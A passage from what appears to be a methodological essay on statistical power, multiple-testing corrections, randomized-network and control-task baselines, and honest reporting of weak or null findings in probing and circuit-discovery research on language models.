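With 50 sentences in each class, the standard deviation of an uninformative probe's AUC is about 0.058. The auditor's AUC of 0.55 is 0.86 standard deviations above chance, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.19. She would have needed an AUC of at least 0.595 for significance.

If 10% of her sentences mention gender and the model separates these perfectly, the purity law limits the expected AUC to 0.595. That is exactly the cut-off, so even the best possible probe would miss the signal half the time. Her approximate 95% interval, 0.44 to 0.66, is compatible both with no gender information and with perfectly readable markers in up to about 18% of the sentences. The score of 0.55 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the model encodes gender.

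### Tests of the theory

Hai and Li tested the law on all four attributes in their six open models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). When every sentence was marked, AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. On their mixed datasets, where 30% of 300 sentences were marked, AUCs were 0.67 to 0.73, which is 0.03 to 0.08 below the theoretical limit.

Two models with an AUC of 1.0 may differ greatly in how far they separate the classes. Any s above about 4 gives an AUC of nearly 1, so age in GPT-2 XL, with an s of about 40, gets the same score as gender in Qwen, with an s of about 8.

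For each combination, Hai and Li estimated s from the fully marked data and used it to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048. These results confirm that unmarked sentences dilute the signal as predicted, but they hardly test the role of s, because the predicted curve barely changes once s exceeds about 6.6. Tests on artificial data with known values of s and α provide better evidence for the role of s. In those tests, the law was accurate to within 0.006 in 35 settings as long as the probe used the ideal direction.

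Trained probes did worse than ideal ones. On the artificial data, they needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical fraction of marked sentences. If the same were true of the auditor's probe, 20 to 25% of her sentences would need markers, not 10%, for it to detect the signal half the time. More flexible probes didn't do better. In 72 settings with real activations, the linear probe detected a signal in 69, a small neural network in 53, and a kernel classifier, also nonlinear, in 46.

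The theory comes from a preprint and has only been tested on a narrow range of cases. Five of the six models date from 2018 or 2019, and each attribute is a contrast between two groups in English. Real activations don't have to form Gaussian clusters, and unmarked sentences aren't always neutral. When Hai and Li applied their gender probes to unmarked sentences about professions, the probes separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female jobs with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. This didn't affect their main results, because the unmarked sentences had random labels. In ordinary text, where labels may follow stereotypes, counting markers would understate the signal.

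### Separating "underpowered" from "unbiased"

Hai and Li propose a rule for null results. Before probing, the auditor measures α in her text and chooses the smallest separation that would matter. The purity law then gives the highest AUC she could expect, and she needs at least

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(AUC − 0.5)²)

test sentences. If she has fewer, she should report that the audit is underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. If she has enough and the probe still doesn't beat chance, the rule lets her report that there is no linear signal of the chosen size. With 10% of sentences marked and a large separation, she would need about 230 sentences on a single held-out set, and about twice as many if she used cross-validation.

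The first part of the rule is sound because it keeps her from certifying a model from only 100 sentences. The second part repeats the mistake Hoenig and Heisey describe, since it treats a nonsignificant result with high power as proof of absence. With 230 sentences, an AUC of 0.56 is just below the significance cutoff of 0.563, so under the rule she would count it as a null result with adequate power. But its 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.63, which includes 0.595, the AUC she planned to detect.

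A one-sided version of the equivalence test fixes this. She can reject a true AUC of 0.595 or more only if the observed AUC is below about 0.532. Between 0.532 and 0.563, the result is inconclusive. The required sample size stays the same, because a probe on activations with no signal would score below 0.532 about 80% of the time. Even a score that low would only exclude a linear signal strong enough to give an AUC of 0.595 or more in this kind of text. Hai and Li caution that what a probe can decode does not measure the harm a model does.

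### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For a null hypothesis H₀ and an alternative H₁, *Replication of null results* defines it as

BF₀₁ = Pr(data given H₀) / Pr(data given H₁).

The odds on H₀ after the study equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, BF₀₁. Values well above 1 favour the null hypothesis, those well below 1 favour the alternative, and those near 1 favour neither. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore distinguish evidence that there is no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

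Under the null hypothesis, the probability that A wins exactly 9 of the researcher's 12 discordant sentences is 220/4,096, or 0.054. Calculating the probability under the alternative requires a prior for A's share of wins. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the 13 possible splits are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/13, or 0.077. The Bayes factor for the null over the alternative is 0.054/0.077, or 0.70. Someone who thought the null hypothesis was 50% likely before seeing the result should lower that only slightly, to 41%.

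The answer depends on the prior:

| What the alternative assumes about A's share of discordant sentences | BF₀₁ |
|---|---|
| Any share from 0 to 100%, all equally plausible | 0.70 |
| Any share from 50 to 100%, all equally plausible | 0.37 |
| Exactly 62.5%, which means a lead of 5 points | 0.32 |
| Exactly 95%, which means a lead of 18 points | 3.1 |

In the last row the data favour the null hypothesis, but only because a 9 to 3 split fits a lead of 18 points so badly. So a researcher who expects huge differences can find "evidence" of no difference in data where A leads by 10 points. This is why *Learning Faces*, a study of how people learn to tell faces apart, used a prior centred on small effects even though earlier effects in its field had been large. The alternative that fits the data best, a share of exactly 75%, gives a Bayes factor of 0.21, so no prior can make the data favour a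 difference by more than about 5 to 1.

Researchers often treat Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as weak evidence, but these limits are only conventions. *Behavioral markers of motor reserve*, which analysed a subgroup of 50 older people, found factors of 0.36 and 0.26, one on each side of 1/3. (The alternative is in the numerator, so low values favour the null hypothesis.) It treated both as weak evidence and didn't claim that either effect was absent. The researcher's test set is too small to give much more than weak evidence for the null. With the first prior in the table, even a 6 to 6 split would have given a BF₀₁ of only 2.9. With 125 discordant sentences, about as many as 625 test sentences would produce, a nearly even split would give about 9.

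These calculations test the null hypothesis that the probes are exactly equally good, but the researcher cares about differences of 5 points or more. She can instead calculate how probable such differences are, given her data. With the uniform prior on the four cells of her table, the probability that the true difference is under 5 points in either direction is about 22%, and the probability that A leads by more is about 78%. Under that prior, gaps of 30 points between layers are not unusual. If she thinks such gaps are rare, she should use a prior that gives more weight to small differences, which will lower the 78%.

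## How selection makes weak results look strong

A significant result from a small study can mislead as badly as a null one. Only large estimates reach significance when a dataset is small, so those that do tend to be too large. Researchers make this worse when they try many layers, classes or settings and report the best result.

### Errors of magnitude and sign

In the invented example, A's lead must be at least 10 points to be significant, so any significant lead would be at least twice a true lead of 5.

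Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose two measures of this problem. They imagine repeating a study many times with the same design, then look only at the significant results. With D for the true difference and d for the estimate in one repetition,

exaggeration ratio = (average of |d| among significant results) / |D|,

sign error rate = share of significant results in which d and D have opposite signs.

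For 60 sentences, 20% disagreement and the exact McNemar test, these work out as follows:

| A's true lead | Power | Average significant gap | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.03 | 15 points | 7.4 | 15% |
| 5 points | 0.08 | 15 points | 3.1 | 1% |
| 16 points | 0.78 | 18 points | 1.1 | almost 0 |

The average significant gap is almost the same in all three rows, so we can infer very little about the size of the true difference from a significant gap in a dataset this small. Gelman and Carlin find the same pattern for normally distributed estimates in general. The exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and sign errors become a problem below about 10%.

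A large sample does not prevent misleading results if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the first child was a girl for 56% of the most attractive parents, compared with 48% of other parents. The 8-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on sex ratios suggested that a true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from this design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the size of the difference eightfold on average.

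The assumed difference has to come from outside the study, such as earlier research. Observed power, which Hoenig and Heisey criticised, instead treats the study's own estimate as the true difference. Gelman and Carlin also warn that the smallest difference that would matter may be larger than the true one. The researcher's 5 points is the smallest difference that matters to her, not a prediction, so she should do the calculation for smaller differences too.

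Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, admits that he wouldn't normally use Type S and M error calculations himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since Gelman's 2014 paper with Carlin recommended the calculations both before and after data collection. They are still useful to a reader judging a result that someone else selected for its significance.

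### How many significant results are true

Low power also reduces the share of significant results that reflect a real difference. Let R be the prior odds that a tested difference is real, and α the false-positive rate. Then

share of true positives = (power × R) / (power × R + α).

Suppose 20 of every 100 comparisons researchers test involve a real difference, so the odds that a tested difference is real (R) are 1 to 4. With a power of 0.8, they detect 16 of the 20. The other 80 comparisons produce 4 false positives at α = 0.05, so 80% of the significant results are true. With a power of 0.1, they detect only 2 real differences and still get 4 false positives, so the share drops to 33%.

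With 60 sentences, the exact McNemar test has an actual false-positive rate of about 2.4%, below the nominal 5%. At the running example's power of 0.08, about 45% of significant results would be true. The prior odds are a guess in every case, and the formula assumes that researchers report every test they run.

### Picking the best layer

Suppose a researcher probes 32 layers for a label with two equally common classes, and no layer carries any information about it. On 60 test sentences, each probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 60), or 6.5 points. The highest of 32 independent normal values averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would score about 63%.

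Layers in a real model aren't independent, because each one modifies the output of the layer before it. Probes on neighbouring layers therefore make many of the same errors. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation r, the best layer's advantage is multiplied by √(1 − r), which reduces it to about 9 points for r = 0.5 and 4 points for r = 0.9.

Selection can also create a gap between two layers. Suppose all the layers are equally good and any two probes disagree on 20% of sentences, as A and B do. The expected gap between the best and worst layers is then c × √(0.20 / (2 × 60)), which is about 10 points for six layers (c = 2.53) and 17 points for 32 (c = 4.14). If A and B were the best and worst of just six layers, chance alone would produce a 10-point gap on average. The p-value of 0.15 is valid only if the researcher chose the two layers before seeing any scores.

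Hai and Li scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for four attributes each, using their mixed datasets. The last layer was never the best, and choosing the best layer instead raised AUC by 0.9 to 6.0 points. This gain can't be negative, because the last layer is one of the options. Both models have 12 layers, so if each layer were equally likely to be the best, there would be about a 50% chance that the last layer was never the best in eight scans. Chance is a less plausible explanation for layer 1 or 2 being the best in five of the eight, although the four attributes share the same sentence contexts and so aren't fully independent tests.

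### Classes, seeds, prompts and metrics

A's 25-point lead on changes of subject stands out because it is the largest of five class results. If the two layers were equally good on every class and the probes disagreed on 20% of sentences, there would still be about a 46% chance of a gap of 25 points or more in at least one class, mostly because two of the classes have only 8 sentences each.

Choosing the best random seed has a smaller effect. In Hai and Li's datasets of 300 sentences, the standard deviation of AUC across the five seeds was 0.004 to 0.015. The best of five seeds is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting only that seed would add at most about 0.017 to the AUC. Different metrics of the same predictions are strongly correlated, so switching between them usually improves the result little. Rewording the prompt before each sentence can change the activations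 and may improve the result more.

A study with 32 layers, two ways of combining token vectors, five seeds, three prompts and three metrics has 2,880 possible analyses. The family of tests consists of every comparison the researcher could have reported, including those she ran and left out. It also includes comparisons she would have run if the first results had looked different, which makes its size hard to count afterwards.

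### Correcting for the number of tests

If m tests are independent and each has a false-positive rate of α, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

When no real effect exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at α = 0.05 is 23% for five tests, 71% for 24 and 81% for 32. Hai and Li measured this rate by running families of 24 tests on pure noise. Without their correction for cross-validation, 83 to 95% of the families contained at least one false positive. The rate exceeded 71% because each uncorrected test had a false-positive rate of 7 to 11%. With the wider spread of 1.4 σ₀ and a Bonferroni correction, the rate was at most 3% in the settings they simulated 1,000 times.

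The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold α by the number of tests, m. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities, so running each test at α/m keeps that probability at or below α, no matter how the tests are correlated.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, to a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and counts the first k results as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive correlation.

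Suppose she compares A's layer with five others and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only the first comparison is significant. At q = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three comparisons pass. Bonferroni suits a study in which a single false claim would do serious harm, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a scan whose results someone will check again.

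Both corrections reduce power. The researcher needs about 625 sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in a single comparison. With a Bonferroni correction, she needs about 930 for five comparisons and 1,280 for 32. With 60 sentences and five comparisons, the correction lowers her power to detect that difference from 0.08 to 0.02.

The loss is worst for small classes. At a threshold of 0.01, the exact test needs at least eight discordant sentences, all favouring the same probe. The change-of-subject class has only eight sentences, so one probe would have to get all of them right and the other all of them wrong.

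A strong signal is much more likely than a weak one to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. Hai and Li tested 216 points on their curves of AUC against the share of marked sentences and found 162 significant results. Of these, 159 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and 109 after Bonferroni correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the threshold for significance, so the results that pass it exaggerate the true effect even more. With five comparisons, A would need a lead of at least 8 sentences, or 13 points, to reach significance. If its true lead were 5 points, any significant result would show a lead more than 2.5 times as large. A corrected p-value supports the claim that a difference exists, but estimating its size still requires fresh data.

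When layers are highly correlated, a permutation test usually retains more power than a Bonferroni correction. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole scan and records the best layer's score. After doing this many times, she checks how often the best score on shuffled labels matches or exceeds the real one. If the layers make nearly the same errors, the best shuffled score won't be much higher than a single layer's, so the test corrects only slightly for the number of layers scanned. With template data, she should shuffle only within each template so that the link between topic and label stays the same.

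### Choosing and testing on different sentences

Another solution is to scan all the layers on half of the researcher's 60 sentences and test only the best-scoring layer on the other half. The chance errors that raised that layer's score on the first half don't carry over, so its score on the second half isn't inflated. However, each half has only 30 sentences, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard deviation of about 9 points.

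Nested cross-validation uses the data more efficiently:

1. Split the templates into outer folds and set one fold aside.
2. Scan the layers by cross-validation within the remaining folds, and choose the best.
3. Train a probe on that layer with all the remaining folds, and test it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and combine the results.

Every choice based on scores, including the seed, prompt or metric, has to be made in step 2. The final score describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe on it. If the selected layer differs between outer folds, the score doesn't measure the performance of any single layer, and the data are too weak to identify the best one. The outer folds share training data, so the earlier warnings about treating folds as independent still apply.

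### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with an untrained BERT. Its weights were random, so it couldn't have learned anything about language. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, and used two methods to look for signs of positive or negative sentiment.

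The correlation analysis correlated each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, with the sentiment labels. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests and describes these weak correlations as unlikely to survive one. A simple probe on each layer also achieved cross-validated accuracy above chance.

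The probe probably succeeds instead by picking up which words are in each sentence. Even in an untrained network, each word has its own random vector, and traces of it survive in the sentence average. A probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. This is real information about sentiment, but it comes from the input words, not from anything the network learned. With more sentences, the probe would probably get better.

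The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure in interpretability research: estimation error, which includes missing corrections for multiple tests; a type of explanation that fits the network badly; several incompatible explanations that fit equally well; and a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. The salmon experiment with BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch. For probes, a larger sample helps with only some of these problems:

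| Problem | Effect of more test sentences | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error in a score | It shrinks | More sentences |
| Choosing the best of many results | The exaggeration shrinks, but false positives remain as common | Correction or nested selection |
| A linear probe misses a nonlinear pattern | None | A different type of probe |
| Two features predict the label equally well | None | Sentences that separate the features |
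| Decodability passes for something the network learned | The result becomes more significant | Randomized networks |

The best of 32 independent chance-level layers is about 13 points above chance with 60 sentences, but only 1.3 points above with 6,000. At either sample size, there is about an 81% chance that at least one of the 32 layers will appear significant at the 0.05 level if the tests are uncorrected.

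The fourth row would apply to the invented example if every excuse contained the word "because" and no other reply did. The probe could then be detecting either excuses or the word. Testing it on a few dozen excuses without "because" might show which, but thousands more sentences written the same way wouldn't.

### Comparing a trained network with randomized ones

A randomized-network control repeats the analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a formal test. The researcher makes B randomized copies, trains a probe on each and compares their scores with the score on the trained network:

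p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below its nominal level for any number of copies B. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100.

The paper applied the test to three tasks, with 100 randomized networks each:

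- For sentiment, it trained probes on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the randomized networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.
- For parts of speech, it used 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the randomized networks, and the differences were much smaller than those from a baseline that always gives the most common answer.
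- For the latitude and longitude of places, it used Pythia-160m and randomized only the layers after the word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the randomized layers, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the randomized ones.

The sentiment result is a null result and needs the same caution as any other. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test could have missed a small advantage for the trained network. The test also used only 100 copies, but a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies to reach.

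Such a test probes all the networks on the same sentences, so the p-value reflects only variation between random networks. Testing whether the advantage would hold for new sentences requires a paired comparison across sentences or templates, like the one between A and B.

Another control is to randomize only some of the network's layers, which shows what those layers contribute. Probing a partly trained checkpoint shows when the information appeared during training. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this wouldn't change the score of a linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

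In the invented example, the probes would have to beat both a constant answer and probes trained on randomized networks before we could claim that the model learned to represent the five kinds of reply. Counter-offers may simply contain words such as "instead", which a probe could detect even in a randomized network.

### Control tasks

An earlier remedy changes the labels and leaves the network alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each distinct word a random label and keep it the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

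selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels may be succeeding mostly by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks on parts of speech, but more selective. Control tasks show how much a probe can learn by itself, and testing it on a randomised network shows how much it can decode when the network is untrained.

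*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for a control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unknown words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective method in the study, although comparisons with random models had suggested the opposite. This happened because activations encode which word they came from, so the control task isn't independent of the network.

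*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) keeps Hewitt and Liang's control tasks but replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. Memorising random labels then counts against a probe even if it is accurate.

Control tasks suit word-level labels best, because the same words occur in both the training and test sets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the method more broadly as giving inputs random labels. But if the researcher gave each of her sentences a random label, a probe could not predict the labels of new sentences. Control accuracy would be at chance, so selectivity would add nothing to the ordinary comparison with chance. She needs a control that preserves any structure a probe might use.

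*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design such a control. Its probes predict whether copying a model's activations from one step of its written reasoning helps the model answer correctly. Earlier steps help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the step's position. One control therefore gives every position its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results had a higher AUC with the real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For the researcher's data, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among the five replies to each request.

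### How much analytic choices matter in circuit discovery

Two studies have measured how much researchers' choices can change a conclusion, though both examined circuit discovery rather than probing. Circuit discovery searches a network for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that accounts for a particular behaviour. A typical method estimates how much each connection affects the output, averages these estimates over many inputs and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

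In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits in three language models on three simple tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. When they resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the search each time, the average similarity was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new datasets from the same source and 0.80 for reworded prompts. Resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 suggests that resampling may overstate how unstable the circuits are.

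Changing the method sometimes had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by measuring how much each circuit overlapped with the most typical one. The lowest overlap was 0.07 on one task, 0.09 on another, and 0.53 on the third. The circuits for the first task had only 3 to 12 connections, so replacing a few could remove most of the overlap.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about GPT-2 Small on one task. He varied seven choices: the search objective, the method of disabling connections, the altered inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published software, and he registered the analysis plan in advance. One search objective didn't run, which left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced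 a circuit.

A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, placed the behaviour in early layers, while the second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in late layers. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, to 59.4%, while fixing the seed made almost no difference.

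Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The study gives every combination equal weight, but real analysts often use the same default settings, so they might agree more often.

These percentages don't apply to probes. Circuit discovery selects from thousands of connections, 32,491 in Mahale's study, and small changes in their scores can change which ones are selected. A probe's accuracy is an average over sentences, so it usually changes less. When a study names the best layer, the risk is much closer to that of circuit discovery, because the study is also choosing among closely ranked scores. A different pooling method, prompt, regularisation setting or metric could each change which layer scores highest.

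Stability under resampling does not by itself justify a claim that one layer is best. If the researcher resampled her 60 sentences, A would lead B in about 95% of the resamples, but this reflects the same 9 to 3 split that gave a p-value of 0.15, so it is not additional evidence. If she had picked A because it scored highest among many layers, the resamples would also contain the sentences that helped it score highest by chance.

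## Why and how to flag a weak finding

The researcher's comparison of probes A and B is inconclusive, and she could simply leave it out of her paper. The argument for reporting it has three premises:

1. An imprecise result still carries some information about the true difference.
2. If researchers drop results because of how they came out, the results that remain are biased.
3. Readers can give less weight to a result that a paper marks as weak, but they can't allow for a result they never see.

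If all three hold, she should report the comparison and mark it as weak.

### Ten studies of one difference

Suppose ten teams each write 60 new sentences and compare the same two layers. A's true lead is 5 points, and the probes disagree on 20% of sentences. In this invented example, A leads by −3, −1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 sentences, which is about as much variation as chance would produce. Only the 9-sentence lead is significant. In that test, the probes disagreed on 13 sentences, which split 11 to 2 in A's favor (p = 0.02).

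| Studies in the average | A's average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.0 points | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| The nine non-significant ones | 3.9 points | 0.1 to 7.6 |
| The significant one | 15.0 points | 3.9 to 26.1 |

The average of all ten studies is correct, but the only significant one gives three times the true lead. More studies wouldn't correct this if the non-significant ones stayed unpublished. With 100 teams, about eight would get a significant result, and their pooled interval would be about 11 to 19 points, which excludes the true value.

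Vasishth and Gelman, in *How to embrace variation and accept uncertainty* (2021), discuss ten reading experiments. In an ungrammatical sentence such as "The bodybuilder who met the trainers were...", people tend to read "were" faster than they would if "trainers" were singular. All ten experiments gave estimates in this direction, and the combined estimate was a speed-up of 35 milliseconds, with an interval of 21 to 49. Only four of the ten found a significant speed-up, so counting significant results makes the evidence look contradictory.

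Even that figure is probably too high, because journals tend to publish significant results. One of the ten experiments found a speed-up of 75 milliseconds with 40 participants. A repeat with 181 participants found a speed-up of 22 milliseconds, with an interval of −3 to 46.

### When the premises hold

A small study adds information only if its errors are independent of those in other studies. If all ten teams had reused the researcher's 12 requests, any quirk in those requests would have affected all ten results, and the pooled interval would have been too narrow.

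The small study also has to measure the same thing as the larger ones. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) compares a linear probe on 512 features with a predictor that uses one explicit feature. In a pilot with 64 prompts, 12 of them for testing, the simple predictor led by 0.832 to 0.814 on one task. The probe overtook it only when the training set grew to somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts. The paper calls the pilot's test set "too small to fix the sign", but it also reports that the probe really was worse with so little training data, which more test prompts wouldn't change. A flag should therefore give the size of the training set if the comparison could depend on it.

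A null result carries almost no information if the test could not have detected a plausible effect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, a 2026 study of emotion in audio, found no effect in individual participants, although its positive controls worked. A power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect, and the paper calls such a result "a negative result about nothing at all".

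The second premise applies only to dropping results because of their outcome. A rule based on sample size doesn't cause this bias if the researcher sets it before seeing the scores. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies how confident language models are when they deceive, reports an AUC only if both classes have at least ten responses. Ten per class is still a low minimum, since a probe would need a true AUC of about 0.83 to have 80% power against chance.

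Readers need a weak finding's standard error (SE) to combine it with other results. A pooled average usually weights each study by 1/SE², so a study with twice the standard error of another counts a quarter as much. Readers can't work out this weight from the word "underpowered" alone.

### Whether readers heed caveats

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for writing that makes results look better than they are. In a randomized trial by Boutron and colleagues, cancer researchers read clinical trial abstracts written with or without spin. According to the systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, those who read the abstracts with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher (interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous, but were more interested in reading the full article.

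So wording can influence even specialists, but the interval is too wide to be sure how large the effect is. The trial compared whole abstracts, so it doesn't show what adding a single caveat would do. Direct evidence is scarce, since only 2 of the 35 reports in the review examined how spin affects readers.

The objection that readers ignore flags is therefore partly right, since a caveat on page 12 probably won't undo a confident claim in the abstract. But readers who see an interval are less prone to all-or-nothing conclusions, as noted earlier, so it is better to put one in the sentence that makes the claim than to correct the claim later.

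Authors also often present null results favourably. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart trials whose main result was not significant. It found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts, often through a focus on significant secondary results or subgroups. Researchers could do the same with a weak probing result by emphasising another layer or class.

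### Clutter, excuses and hopeless datasets

A scan of 32 layers and five classes produces 160 scores, and flagging every weak one separately could crowd a paper. One appendix table can hold them all, with a single sentence in the main text. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which probes for the intermediate values in a model's arithmetic, does this well. Its appendix lists each analysis with its status and outcome. One entry is marked "UNCLEAR" because a gain of 6.4 points fell short of a threshold of 8.25 set in advance, and another is marked "unscorable" because a sanity check failed.

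A more serious objection is that a caveat can excuse a bad design. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) probes language models for signs that their answers are correct. It reports that its bootstrap merged repeated draws and that it had no separate data for choosing the layer, so it compares point estimates and makes no claims about significance or equivalence. The disclosure is candid, and the paper explains how to repair the calculation, but readers still have no reliable interval for the estimates.

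A weak design is still weak after the researcher flags it. If she could have written 600 more sentences in a week, a reviewer can fairly ask her to do so. A detailed flag makes that request easier because it shows how many sentences were missing.

Some datasets are too small to analyse. With only 8 changes of subject, a significant difference between the layers was nearly impossible, so a test adds nothing. The researcher can still report the counts, 6 right for layer A and 4 for layer B, but a percentage or a ranking would suggest that she had learned more than she did. She can also publish the sentences so that others can pool them with their own data.

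More data may not strengthen a weak finding. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an experiment on how a model decides to refuse requests. The interval for one ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9. A calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number of further examples would narrow it enough, because the model already refused nearly every test request and had no room to change, so Reblitz-Richardson cancelled the larger run. In such a case, it is useful to report that the measurement failed and why.

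### What a flag contains

| Item | What the researcher would report |
|---|---|
| Sentences and independent units per class | 20 plain refusals, 14 excuses, 10 delays, 8 counter-offers and 8 changes of subject, written for 12 requests |
| Estimate and interval | A leads by 10 points (95% interval −1 to 21, or about −9 to 29 if results within a request correlate at 0.5) |
| Minimum detectable difference | 16 points at 80% power, assuming 60 independent sentences and 20% disagreement |
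| Comparisons run | Six: one overall and one for each class, with both layers chosen before she saw any scores |
| Verdict | Inconclusive about differences of 5 points or more |
| Data that would settle it | About 625 independent sentences to detect a 5-point lead, or 685 to show equivalence if the layers are equal |

She should also say how many of the 12 requests the examples in each class come from, because eight changes of subject written for eight different requests are stronger evidence than eight written for two.

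The assumptions matter as much as the minimum detectable difference. If her effective sample size is only 20 and the probes disagree on 20% of sentences, no lead would give her 80% power. Where no formula applies, simulation can estimate the minimum detectable difference. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, planted artificial effects of known size and counted how often its test detected them. Power reached about 80% at an effect size of 1.5 and was too low below about 1. The paper concludes that a null result should be reported with this "detection floor".

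Reblitz-Richardson recommends reporting the minimum detectable effect (MDE) in the same sentence as the null result, because "A null without an MDE has no teeth." This is good advice as long as the interval is reported too, since the MDE alone can't show which differences the data rule out.

The last item requires specifying the difference to be detected. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how language models store memories, found a difference of 0.009 with an interval of −0.014 to 0.033. It estimates that detecting an effect of that size would take 10 to 15 times as many examples, and it states that its data can't distinguish a small effect from none. But this sample-size target depends on a noisy pilot estimate, so a target based on the smallest difference that matters would be more useful.

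### Four verdicts

The position of the interval determines the verdict. With a difference of interest of 5 points, the rules are:

| Verdict | Where the interval lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical equivalence | The 90% interval is entirely between −5 and 5 | A leads by 2 points on 5,000 sentences |
| A difference that matters | The 95% interval is entirely above 5 or entirely below −5 | A leads by 10 points on 625 sentences (7 to 13) |
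| A difference of uncertain size | The 95% interval excludes 0 but includes differences smaller than 5 | The ten pooled studies (1.4 to 8.6) |
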